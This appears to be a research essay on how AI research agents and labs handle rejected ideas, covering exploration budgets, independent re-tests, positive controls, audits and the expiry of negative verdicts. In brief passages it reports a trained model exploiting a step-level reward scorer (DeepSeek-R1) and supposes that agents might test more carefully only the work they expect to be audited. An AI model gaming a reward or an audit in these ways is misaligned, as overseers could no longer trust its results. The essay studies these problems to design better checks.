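Consider the agent with a known method that succeeds half the time and a new method about which it knows nothing. With Thompson sampling, after *f* failures in a row, the chance that its next trial uses the new method is

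(1/2)ᶠ⁺¹

The agent's chance of trying the new method is 25% after one failure, 12.5% after two, and about one in 2,000 after ten. The chance stays the same until the agent tries the new method again, because using the known method provides no evidence about the new one. The agent always returns to the new method eventually, but after ten failures this could take thousands of decisions.

However, the formula treats every failure as separate evidence. If all ten failures came from one bug, the chance of another trial would still fall to one in 2,000. In the earlier common-cause example, ten tests gave only about as much evidence as two independent ones. An agent that counted ten such failures as two would try the method again 12.5% of the time. Thompson sampling can therefore protect a direction from bad luck, but it protects against a shared flaw only if the calculation accounts for that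 flaw.

A rule that works for one agent may also not work for many. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, in *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*, found that for many common strategies, success in isolation and success in a network of learners are essentially unrelated. An organisation should therefore evaluate a minimum budget for rejected methods by its effect on the whole portfolio. If each of ten agents independently reserves 5% of its trials for rejected methods, there is a 60% chance that none of them is testing one at any given moment.

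### Directions that start slowly

Both approaches need some evidence about each direction, and a short test provides it with the least effort. But some good ideas look bad at first. Researchers who tune the settings of machine-learning models have studied this problem closely, because training every candidate to the end takes too much computing time.

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied successive halving, a method Karnin and colleagues had proposed in 2013. It divides a budget equally among the candidates, trains each briefly, discards the worse half, and repeats until one remains. The survivors get more training in each round.

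This works if the early ranking resembles the final one. Jamieson and Talwalkar showed that an early comparison of two candidates is certain to be right only when each candidate's loss is within half the gap between the two final losses of its own final value. If nobody knows how quickly the losses settle, no amount of training can prove that a candidate won't end up the best.

In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) responded by running several elimination schedules, some of which train candidates much longer before dropping any. One example allows each candidate up to 81 epochs, or passes through the training data, and keeps about a third of the candidates after each round.

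| Candidates at the start | Epochs before the first cut | Total epochs used |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 (no early cut) | 405 |

A candidate that overtakes the others only after 50 epochs would probably be cut in the top row but would have time to succeed in the bottom row. The bottom row therefore works like an exploration floor. Running all five schedules takes 1,701 epochs, about four times as many as the most aggressive one alone, and the bottom row uses about a quarter of that total.

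Hyperband draws new random candidates for each schedule, so a slow starter discarded in one does not get another chance in the next. This works well enough when the candidates are interchangeable settings. An organisation that wants to protect a particular research direction would have to put that direction into a schedule that runs candidates for longer before discarding any.

The experiments only partly support patience. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the best single schedule was neither the most aggressive nor the most patient, and Hyperband did nearly as well. But on two of three harder image datasets, repeating the most aggressive schedule beat every other method, including Hyperband, by a wide margin, and on the third it nearly tied for first. Across the three datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than training every random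 candidate to the end.

Early elimination was clearly worthwhile in these experiments, and waiting longer as a precaution often turned out to be unnecessary. New research directions may need more patience, because Li and colleagues were adjusting the settings of software that already worked, whereas an agent with a new idea may get no useful signal until it has written and debugged the code.

### Keeping unlike candidates

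Another way to protect a weak direction is to stop it from competing directly with strong ones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that does this with an archive. The user chooses features that distinguish kinds of solutions, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into cells. Each cell holds the best solution of its kind found so far. The algorithm picks a stored solution at random, modifies a copy of it, and tests the copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

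A slow but very light robot keeps its place even if all the heavier robots are faster, because only a better robot of the same height and weight can replace it. Keeping such robots can also help the search for the best robot overall, because a modified copy of one kind is sometimes an excellent example of another. Mouret and Clune found better overall solutions this way than with standard search methods, though they described their experiments as preliminary.

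An archive with one cell for each research direction would let a laboratory keep its best attempt at every direction and occasionally build on each one. The archive would store working code as well as a verdict, so a later agent would not have to start again. But a crashed run produces no score to record, and a bug could lower a good idea's score enough for a worse one to replace it. Someone also has to choose the features that define the cells, and a poor choice could put two very different ideas in the same cell.

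The problem also arises in evolutionary program search, where a language model repeatedly modifies programs and a fixed test scores the results. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, credit FunSearch and AlphaEvolve with establishing this approach. They warn that rapid early gains from one strategy often concentrate later work on a narrow family of solutions, and that sharing notes can make agents more likely to follow the leading approach. Dividing the programs into separate populations can help, because each program then competes only with others in its own population.

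Organon instead lets an agent change the search as it proceeds. At first, the system favours programs with high scores. If one family of programs gets most of the attempts but has stopped improving, the agent can measure how much effort each family receives and direct more attempts to neglected ones. Organon did better than the competing systems on all ten tasks in one programming benchmark. But the comparison covered the whole system, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from keeping different families.

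### What a cheap probe costs

A laboratory could also use the other remedies that Jonard and colleagues compared, such as letting separate groups of agents exchange results only occasionally, or giving agents stronger initial beliefs so that one failure shifts those beliefs less. But Jonard and colleagues found that gains in accuracy often required a lot of additional resources, so the amount a laboratory reserves for rejected directions matters as much as the benefits of reserving it.

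Suppose an organisation has rejected 200 directions after testing one idea from each, and a direction works only if that idea does. At the earlier rate of 4.5%, about nine of them work. The organisation then runs a quick $500 probe on all 200 directions, with 40% power compared with 60% for a full test. The probes cost $100,000 and recover about 3.6 working directions, or about $28,000 each. With a 5% false-positive rate, they also produce nearly ten false alarms, so only about one in four positive results is correct.

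This calculation assumes the probes do not repeat the original mistakes. In the common-cause example, a shared flaw accounted for 62.5% of the missed ideas. If the probes have the same flaw, they can't detect any of those ideas, so they recover only about 1.3 directions, at $75,000 each. The number of false alarms stays the same.

The organisation should continue to probe a direction while

chance that it works × chance that the probe detects it × value if it works > cost of the probe + expected cost of follow-up

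The chance of detection must account for any flaw the probe shares with the original test. The follow-up cost includes the cost of testing false alarms. If each positive probe leads to a $5,000 test that always gives the right answer, follow-up adds about $330 to the cost of a $500 probe. The table shows how much a direction must be worth to justify each further probe.

| Probe | Chance that the direction works, no shared flaw | Value needed | Chance that it works, shared flaw | Value needed |
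|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5% | $46,000 | 4.5% | $115,000 |
| Second, if the first fails | 2.9% | $70,000 | 4.0% | $179,000 |
| Third, if both fail | 1.8% | $107,000 | 3.8% | $280,000 |

A direction worth $80,000 would justify two probes if there is no shared flaw, but no probes if there is. With the flaw, two failed probes barely reduce the chance that the direction works. But if it does work, this kind of probe probably can't detect it, so repeating the probe makes less sense after each failure.

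An organisation with a limited budget also has to weigh rejected directions against new ideas. If 10% of new ideas work, the same $500 probe finds a working one for every $12,500 spent, less than half the cost of recovering a working idea that was rejected. Most of the budget should therefore go to new ideas, as supporters of acting on negative reports argue.

Some rejected directions are much better candidates for probing than others. Suppose 50 of the 200 rejections followed crashes that had nothing to do with the ideas. Each of those 50 still has a 10% chance of working, so they include about five of the nine working directions. Probing only these 50 would recover about two directions for $25,000, or $12,500 each, the same rate as for new ideas. Probing the other 150 would cost about $48,000 for each direction recovered. The advantage would shrink if the probes crashed for the same reasons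 as the original tests.

The organisation could also use the probe to test another idea from the rejected direction. That idea has the usual 10% chance of working, unless the first failure is evidence against the whole direction.

### How thinly to spread the money

A common objection to budget floors is that a small budget divided among many directions pays only for weak tests, which produce more false negatives. The noise in Prime Intellect's training runs shows how serious this could be. Suppose each working idea lowers the loss by 0.001, and the organisation can afford 200 comparisons, each with one run of the old recipe and one of the new.

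| How the organisation uses 200 comparisons | Power | Working directions recovered | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each of 200 directions | 14% | 1.2 | 10 |
| Eight for each of 25 directions | 46% | 0.5 | 1 |

Spreading the comparisons thinly recovers more than twice as many working directions but produces about eight times as many false alarms, so it is a good choice only when follow-up tests take few resources. It also stops working if each experiment has a minimum cost. For example, a $200 probe will always fail if an agent needs $400 of work to build the idea.

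The larger danger is that later agents will misread the results. The thin probes also produce about 189 negative reports, and each lowers a direction's chance of working only from 4.5% to 4.1%. If the shared memory lists each report as another failure, a direction will appear to have failed twice, even though the second test would probably have failed even if the direction worked. The organisation should record each probe's power with its result, or keep failed probes out of the memory.

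Another objection is that there is no limit to the number of bad ideas. If every rejected direction were guaranteed 0.1% of the total budget, 1,000 rejections would use all of it. The budget for rejected directions therefore has to be a fixed total, so each direction's share shrinks as rejections accumulate. Suppose an organisation rejects 200 directions a month and probes 50 at random. After a year, about 1,800 would be waiting, and each would have less than a 3% chance of a probe in the next month. The chance would never reach zero, but many directions would wait for years. This is a good reason to first probe the directions with the weakest evidence against them.

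Wu and O'Connor (2021) warn that measures to keep research diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. A funding floor for rejected directions can limit this delay, because a 5% floor takes 5% of the resources from the main work and everyone still sees all the results. Restricting communication, which produces the Zollman effect, can slow the whole community.

### Who chooses the probes

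A minimum budget for rejected directions helps much less if one model chooses which of them to test. The model may select those most similar to the directions it already rates highly and pass over those it misunderstands. Telling it to explore may not be enough. Ahmed and colleagues describe SwarmResearch, a system in which a central agent assigns work to separate branches of a search. The agent gave nearly all the work to the branches that looked best, even after researchers had written prompts to correct this.

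Choosing some of the rejected directions to retest by lottery would give every rejected direction a chance that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Half the budget could go to the directions with the weakest evidence against them and half to a random draw. The random half would probably recover fewer working directions per dollar, but it would show whether the budget is worth keeping.

For example, suppose an organisation probed 200 randomly chosen directions and confirmed no successes. That would happen only about 3% of the time if the assumptions in the cost example were right, so the organisation would have reason to doubt them. It might conclude that fewer than 4.5% of its rejected directions work, and reduce the floor. But choosing directions by lottery can't correct a flaw that the probes share with the original tests. With such a flaw, as in the $75,000 case, the organisation would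 confirm no successes about 26% of the time even though nine of the directions work.

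## Re-testing negative results by independent means

A useful re-test replaces the parts of the first test that could have caused a false negative, because a second test with the same flaw will fail for the same reason.

| What the two tests share | Error the re-test would repeat | What replacing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A misunderstanding of the method, or a habit such as giving up after one run | Little for another developer's model, much more for a human expert |
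| Code | A bug in the implementation or in a library it uses | Agent time to build the idea again, including attempts that fail |
| Data | A sample that is too small or leaves out the cases where the idea helps | Little for new text or random seeds, but perhaps a whole new study for patients |
| Metric | A scoring error, or a measure that misses the benefit | Little to re-score saved models, more if people have to agree on a new measure |
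| Knowledge of the first verdict | Stopping at the first bad result because the tester expected one | Almost no computing, but the tester loses useful warnings |

Re-testing with a different model is usually easy, but models from different developers still share many errors. Human experts are not fully independent either. Bowkis and colleagues list biases common among human reviewers, and assumptions and methods shared across a field, as sources of correlated error.

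A new tester who replaces the code should work from the original proposal without seeing the first implementation. Some of these attempts will fail. When Ron and colleagues asked coding agents for 69 versions of one program, 12 attempts produced no program, 5 programs crashed immediately and 4 gave wrong answers in a short acceptance test. At that rate, an organisation needs about three attempts for every two usable implementations.

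A scoring error can affect every experiment that uses the same script. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) investigates why some home-trained language models followed instructions less well than OpenAI's originals. When Thomas asked ChatGPT to check a draft of the write-up, it noticed a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing the bug changed the ranking of Thomas's own models, though OpenAI's stayed ahead. A change like that could reverse a laboratory's decision about which method to drop. A laboratory that has kept its trained models can rescore them without any new training.

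Hiding the first verdict from the tester is difficult because the failure record may also contain information the tester needs. In Wang's brain-signal task, the agent passed because it had learned from a record that neural networks ran too slowly. One compromise is to give the tester such technical warnings without the conclusion, and to mix re-tests with new ideas so that the tester doesn't know which is which.

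Replacing every part of the original test at once gives the best chance of recovering a good idea, but it does not reveal what went wrong the first time. If the result reverses, the organisation should then change one part at a time to find the cause, because a bug in one agent's code probably affected a single idea, whereas a faulty metric may have affected hundreds.

### Programs written separately that failed together

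People or agents who work separately may still make the same mistakes. Some engineers wanted to make critical software safer by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote, and their reliability estimates assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

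Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing the work. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used different cases for each version, because a single set might have filtered out a fault that many versions shared. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

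Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

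Drawing the programs from two universities did not prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both, and about half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer's precision is limited. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults also found in other programs.

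Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations: some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and ordinary testing may remove individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If the second explanation also holds for research agents, better debugging would leave fewer errors overall, but agents would have a larger proportion of the remaining errors in common.

The shared specification might also have misled several programmers in the same way. The Shape of Code notes that people often raise this possibility, but its author knows of no published study of it. Knight and Leveson doubted that it explained their results, because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Similarly, a tester who works only from the first agent's summary of a research idea will inherit any misreading in that summary.

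The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. Later experiments also found correlated failures, though to varying degrees.

When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents, joint failures were less than four times the expected number. This excess looked smaller, though one very unreliable program accounts for most of the expected number. Within each of the three programming languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, when between 3 and 24 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Using different coding tools made little difference. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of those built with the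 same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those built with different tools.

An organisation therefore has to measure how independent its re-tests are. It could test the same 100 ideas, all already known to work, with both the original set-up and the re-test set-up. The more ideas both set-ups wrongly reject, beyond the number expected if their errors were independent, the less a re-test adds. If the organisation plans several re-tests, comparing set-ups two at a time may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated.

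### Positive controls

Those 100 ideas would serve as positive controls, which are tests of effects that researchers already know exist. If an experiment cannot detect a known effect, its failure to detect an unknown one is only weak evidence that the unknown effect doesn't exist.

In an April 2026 note, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, described a bug in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, each with a new version of the training code. One setting in that code, *window_size*, did nothing because the compiled program silently ignored it. A control could have exposed the bug, but people missed it for months, until an AI system called Station found it. The official history credits Station's record to both the system and a person,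 so it is unclear how much of the work the system did alone.

Anyone who varied this setting in that period would have found no effect, however many seeds they used. They would have got the same result with another model, new data or a different metric if they kept the compiled code, so the negative result would have looked unusually well replicated. METR does not report that anyone tested the setting and gave up on it.

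A simple control for this kind of fault is to give the setting an extreme value that should damage training and check that the loss gets worse. If it doesn't, the setting probably isn't reaching the model. This check could take a single run. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours for about 10,000 runs on a version of the same task, or roughly 1.4 GPU-hours per run.

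However, testing an extreme value shows only that the setting takes effect. The experiment could pass this check and still be too noisy to detect a small improvement. To measure the experiment's power, the organisation needs controls with effects about as large as those it hopes to find.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* provides 19 ready-made controls, each a task based on a past NanoGPT record. The agent gets the previous record's training script, sometimes with hints, and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next record. If an organisation mixed these tasks with its agents' ordinary work and the agents found 12 of the 19 improvements, it would estimate their power at 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 84%. This would rule out a power of 20%, the worst row of the first table on rejected ideas, but could not distinguish 60% from 80%.

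The estimate would probably be too high. METR warns that models may have met the speedrun's ideas in their training data, so an agent might persist with an improvement because it recognises it. The public record also leaves out ideas that failed, including good ones that nobody managed to build or detect. An organisation's own unpublished improvements would make better controls, but it may have few.

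When agents miss a control they used to find, the organisation should look for a fault in the code or metric and set aside the negative verdicts made since the last successful control. One control can check many verdicts at once, so it takes much less work than re-testing each rejected idea.

### Choosing which verdicts to re-test

Organisations already re-test some positive claims. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, an account of a coding contest, states that the company independently reproduced every submission on its record leaderboard. Doing the same for every failed idea would take far more work, so an organisation has to choose which ones to re-test.

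An organisation can choose which negative verdicts to re-test by expected value, giving priority to ideas that would be valuable and whose first tests were weak, or it can choose at random. Suppose it has 400 negative verdicts, of which 18 (4.5%) are wrong. In 100 cases the AI agent's code crashed, and 10 of those ideas work. The other 300 had proper tests, and 8 of them work. The organisation can run 40 re-tests with 80% power and a standard of proof strict enough to make false positives negligible. All the ideas would be equally valuable if they worked.

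| How it chooses 40 of the 400 | Working ideas recovered, on average | Estimated share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the 100 crashes | 3.2 | 10% |
| At random from all 400 | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| 20 from the crashes, 20 from the rest | 2.0 | 4.5%, after weighting |

Re-testing the weakest verdicts recovers more than twice as many ideas as re-testing the same number at random. But if an organisation applied the 10% error rate from the weakest verdicts to all 400, it would conclude that 40 were wrong, when only 18 are. It would also leave untested the 300 verdicts it trusts, where a shared flaw could go unnoticed for longest.

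The last row is a compromise. Each re-test of a crash represents 5 verdicts and each other re-test represents 15, so the organisation can weight the results and estimate the total. But a single reversal among the 20 trusted verdicts adds 15 to the raw total, before any correction for power, so the estimate can change sharply by chance.

Whichever method it uses, the organisation should draw the sample from a complete list, after the agents have recorded their verdicts. If agents knew in advance which ideas someone would check, they might test those more carefully.

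### A random audit of 400 verdicts

Suppose the organisation doesn't know how many of its 400 verdicts are wrong. It re-tests 40 chosen at random and reverses 3 of them. That is 7.5%, which would correspond to 30 of the 400.

The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 20.4%, or from 6 to 82 verdicts. An audit of this size would produce three or more reversals only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit. A common approximation gives −0.7% to 15.7%, but a rate can't be negative, and the upper limit is too low. The Shape of Code warns about using this approximation when probabilities are close to zero and notes that standard statistical software can do the exact calculation.

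Some of the three reversals may be false positives. If a re-test wrongly shows an improvement 5% of the time, 40 re-tests of ideas that don't work will produce two reversals on average, and three or more about one time in three. The audit so far is therefore consistent with every original verdict being right. Each reversal needs to be confirmed in a further test with a stricter standard. Testing only three ideas again takes little extra work, so the organisation can make these tests much larger.

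Errors in the other direction also matter, since a re-test with limited power will miss some of the ideas that work. If *R* is the share of verdicts that reverse, *w* the power of the re-test and *a* its false-positive rate, the estimated share of wrong verdicts is

(R − a) / (w − a)

With 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a reversal rate of 7.5% implies that about 4.5% of the verdicts are wrong, or 18 of the 400. Applying the formula to the ends of the interval for the reversal rate gives a range of 0 to 28% for wrong verdicts.

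Confirmation can change this estimate greatly. Suppose the whole procedure, including confirmation, finds 60% of the ideas that work and wrongly passes one in a thousand of those that don't. The estimate then rises to about 12%, or 49 verdicts, if all three reversals are confirmed, and falls to about 4%, or 16 verdicts, if only one is.

The formula also assumes that the re-test's errors are independent of the original test's errors. In the common-cause example, a re-test with the same flaw as the original would find only 30% of the wrongly rejected ideas, not 60%. An organisation that used 60% in the formula would underestimate its error rate by more than half. Positive controls can help to estimate *w* correctly, but only if they include ideas that the original set-up missed.

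Expanding the audit to 160 re-tests would take four times the work and make the interval roughly half as wide, at about 4% to 13% if 12 results were reversed. Forty re-tests may be enough if the organisation only wants to know whether it has a very serious problem, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

### When a re-test is worth more than a new idea

Re-tests use computing and expert time that could go to new work. In the optimizer experiments, reliably confirming a small improvement takes about 104 runs if each uses a different seed. Auditing 40 ideas to that standard would take roughly 5,800 GPU-hours, about 40% of what Prime Intellect's agents used in their two weeks of experiments in May. An organisation could use less computing by starting with a smaller test of each idea, but the smaller test would miss more of the ideas that work.

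Re-testing a typical rejected idea is a worse use of money than testing a new one, because the re-test would have to cost less than half as much to recover as many working ideas per dollar. A re-test saves the effort of finding the idea, and reusing the first agent's code and data would save more. But an independent re-test has to replace that code and data, so the least expensive re-tests are often the least informative.

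Re-testing an idea can be better than testing a new one when the first test provided almost no evidence. For example, if an idea had a 30% chance of working and its code crashed for an unrelated reason, it still has a 30% chance, compared with 10% for an average new idea. Re-tests also become more attractive as a field runs out of promising new ideas.

A check for a shared flaw may be worthwhile even if the flaw is unlikely. Suppose 40 negative verdicts depend on one scoring script, which has a 5% chance of containing a fault that hides every improvement. If one idea in ten works, a faulty script would have hidden about four working ideas, and re-testing all 40 with 60% power would recover 2.4 of them on average. A control that reliably detects the fault would therefore lead to an average of 0.12 recovered ideas, compared with 0.06 working ideas found by testing one new idea. The control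 might take only a few runs. Re-testing the 40 ideas would take more, but would be needed only if the control found the fault.

Expert time may limit re-testing more than compute does. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. If a GPU-hour costs $3, the same money would pay for about 600 training runs of the kind Prime Intellect's agents used. At prices like these, agents should do most of the re-testing, while experts choose the metrics and controls and examine the few verdicts that reverse. In the audit of 40 verdicts, an expert would have three cases to study. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people who must review large volumes of AI-generated research quickly are more likely to miss mistakes, which is another reason to give experts only a few cases.

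## How long negative results stay true and when they should expire

A re-test can show that a negative verdict was wrong from the start, but a correct verdict can also go out of date. If an agent finds that a method runs too slowly, an independent repeat on the same day will confirm the result. Two years later, the method may work well on faster hardware, and the entry in the failure memory would then be false.

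An organisation can look for wrong verdicts immediately by re-testing with a different model, code or metric. It can find outdated verdicts only after conditions have changed, which is why a verdict might need an expiry date.

When a re-test reverses a verdict, the organisation can find out why by running the new test under the old conditions. If the idea also works under the old conditions, the original verdict was wrong. If it works only under the new conditions, the verdict was right but has expired, and other verdicts that depended on the old conditions may have expired too.

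### Agents that reopened their own rejections

In Prime Intellect's experiments, agents kept changing the recipe for training a small language model, so a negative result could go out of date within days. Claude Opus 5 had stopped tuning β2, a setting that typically controls how quickly an optimizer reduces the weight of old gradients. After its recipe changed, it tuned β2 again and set a new record.

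Each time the stronger models added a component, they removed the existing ones in turn to see which still helped, and they retried ideas that had previously done nothing. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalization step had made them useless. Positive results can also expire, but they are easier to recheck because the component is still in the recipe.

A change that makes training worse on its own can still help when combined with another. When single changes stopped producing gains, Claude Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that had each made training worse, and found some pairs that improved it. For example, a higher learning rate might make training unstable and a cap on updates might slow it down, but the cap could keep training stable at the higher rate. One late retest saved 31 steps, about 5% of the best run's total improvement over the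 baseline.

In such a pair, both original verdicts remain correct, but they aren't evidence against combining the two changes. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Forty rejected changes make 780 pairs, which would take about 1,100 GPU-hours at one run each, so an agent needs a reason to try a particular pair.

Prime Intellect describes re-tests that succeeded but does not report how many confirmed the old result. The experiments show that negative results can expire quickly when a recipe keeps changing, but not how often this happens.

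### Neural networks after 1969

The best-known abandoned direction in AI is the neural network. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early network that learned to classify patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what the simplest version could not compute. Many researchers took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed, and neural networks did not return to the centre of AI until the late 1980s.

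Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, used interviews with researchers and funders to argue that the field's decline began before the book appeared, contrary to the popular account that the book ended the field. Two other important groups, at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute, had already given up neural networks. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the US Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book's publication. ARPA, the agency that could afford such grants, preferred symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols according to rules.

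On this account, the book was a final push. A later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996), argued that the "official" interpretation of the proofs resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. Papert (1988) accepted that people had read the book as proof that the approach was dead, but wrote that it had demonstrated "something much less than this".

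Olazaran treats technical superiority as the outcome of a scientific controversy, never its cause. A reader who rejects that premise can still accept the chronology, but the chronology doesn't show how much the technical problems contributed. Those problems were serious because nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers.

The rejection combined three claims, which lasted for very different lengths of time.

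| Claim | Basis in 1969 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer perceptrons have strict limits | Mathematical proof | It is still true |
| Adding layers will not help much | Minsky and Papert's intuition | It was wrong |
| Nobody can train networks with several layers well | Experience | It was true, then expired |

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in 1970 that the single-layer machine was not a typical perceptron and that the potential of more complex ones was mostly unexplored. A record that kept the three claims separate would have supported his objection. It could also have included a condition for reopening the direction, namely the arrival of a method for training several layers.

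In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that such networks could learn by back-propagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how to adjust each connection. But Paul Werbos had developed a similar algorithm in the 1970s and met resistance when he proposed applying it to neural networks. An expiry event therefore has little effect unless someone notices it and checks which verdicts depend on it. Even an immediate re-test might have failed for lack of computing power, as Olazaran lists more powerful computers among the many things that made the revival possible.

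### Two recent rejections by AI companies

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper on its reasoning model, which unusually included a section on unsuccessful attempts. One attempt used a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer as well as the result. DeepSeek found that steps were hard to define and check, and that the model being trained could learn to exploit the scorer. The other used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations, as game-playing programs do. Text offered too many continuations, and the model that guided the search was hard to train.

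DeepSeek added that these failures did not mean the methods could not work. Two weeks earlier, Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft had reported in *rStar-Math* (2025) that combining tree search with step-by-step scoring raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 58.8% to 90%. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so both results could be right.

DeepSeek itself returned to a related idea that November. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it trained one model to judge the reasoning in mathematical proofs and used that model's scores to train another. The judge graded whole proofs, so this did not contradict the earlier negative result on scoring individual steps. But it showed that checking reasoning, one of the recorded obstacles, had become easier in at least one field.

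Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar decision about sparse autoencoders in March 2025. These are networks that break down a language model's internal activity into many features that researchers hope people can understand. The team tested whether the features helped detect harmful intent in users' messages, including unfamiliar kinds of message. A simple classifier that used the model's raw activity did better, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

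Later work mostly narrowed this conclusion. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that the poor results came from tasks in which researchers already knew what they were looking for. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a new set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. The original result may well still hold for detecting harmful messages. An organisation that recorded only "sparse autoencoders do not work" would have lost the distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones.

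### Correct rejections leave few stories

Like the history of stomach ulcers, these cases cannot show how often negative verdicts fail to last, because few people write about abandoned directions that never worked. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers say they would have succeeded with one more year or another million dollars. His own rule of thumb was that a funding programme makes 80–90% of its progress within a few years. If most of those researchers were wrong, a representative sample of abandoned directions would support early rejection much more than the history of neural networks does.

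To avoid this bias, researchers have to choose a group of conclusions at the outset and follow all of them. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues did this with 100 reviews of medical evidence from 1995 to 2005 in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007). They looked for later findings that would change each review substantially, for example by making an effect statistically significant or changing its size by half. Half of the reviews needed updating within 5.5 years, and 23% within two years. For 7%, the new evidence already existed when the review came out.

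If the risk is constant, a median of 5.5 years means about a 12% chance of change each year. But many of these changes did not involve a seemingly useless treatment turning out to work, so the rate for negative verdicts alone was probably lower. AI tools also change faster than most medical treatments, so the medical figure is a poor estimate for AI research.

An organisation could estimate how often its negative results expire by choosing 100 well-tested ones at random and repeating the tests a year later under current conditions. If five results reversed, the 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate would run from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The organisation would also have to repeat those five tests under the old conditions to tell which results had expired and which had been wrong from the start.

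### Expiry by date and by event

The simplest rule is for a negative result to expire on a set date, such as one year after the test. Nobody has to know why the idea failed to apply this rule, so it also covers changes that nobody anticipated. However, the date is somewhat arbitrary, since a mathematical proof will still be true in a year, while a result about one training recipe may be out of date in a week.

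The alternative is to name events that should reopen a verdict. Several negative results described earlier have an obvious one.

| Event | Verdict to reopen |
|---|---|
| A stronger base model | A proposal that EvoScientist's agents could not get to run |
| Faster hardware | The neural networks that ran out of time in Wang's brain-signal task |
| A changed recipe | Opus 5's rejected β2 setting |
| A new metric or purpose | Sparse autoencoders, which did poorly at detecting harmful intent |
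| The discovery of a bug | Any test of *window_size* while the NanoGPT code ignored that setting |

The last event reveals a wrong verdict, not an outdated one, but an organisation can find the affected records in the same way.

Event-based expiry works only if the record contains the conditions of the original test. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps such records for mathematical research. Its agents develop a conjecture and its proof together, so the statement they are trying to prove can change. The record of a failed route should identify the exact step that failed, the assumptions in force at that step, and why it does not work.

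The system also records which results depend on which others. When an agent revises a conjecture, the software resets the reviews linked to the old version, and a language model judges which earlier results still apply. An old counterexample counts against the new version only if it satisfies the new assumptions and violates the new conclusion. For example, the number 2 refutes the claim that every prime number is odd, but not the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, because 2 doesn't meet the new assumption.

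In one investigation, an agent's proof relied on a fixed limit on how sharply a function could curve, but another step produced a function that exceeded the limit. The system rejected the part of the proof that used the limit, left the conjecture open, and kept a weaker limit that held close to the solution. Later work established the conditions for using the weaker limit and led to a conditional version of the result. A record that listed the conjecture as a failure would have discouraged that work.

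Miao and colleagues also ran the system on this problem without the part that rechecks results after a revision. A language-model reviewer's score fell from 7 to 3 out of 7, and the human score fell from 6 to 2. But they compared only one submission from each version, so some of the difference could be luck. The system also mainly rechecks results that support a proof, so this is indirect evidence for reopening failures.

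Laboratory experiments are harder to record in this way because nobody can list every relevant condition. In one of Prime Intellect's traces, Kimi K3 tried to improve a step that evens out the strengths of an update's components. The standard version left the strengths between 0.68 and 1.13 times the target. K3 found coefficients that brought them very close to the target, but training ended with a slightly higher loss.

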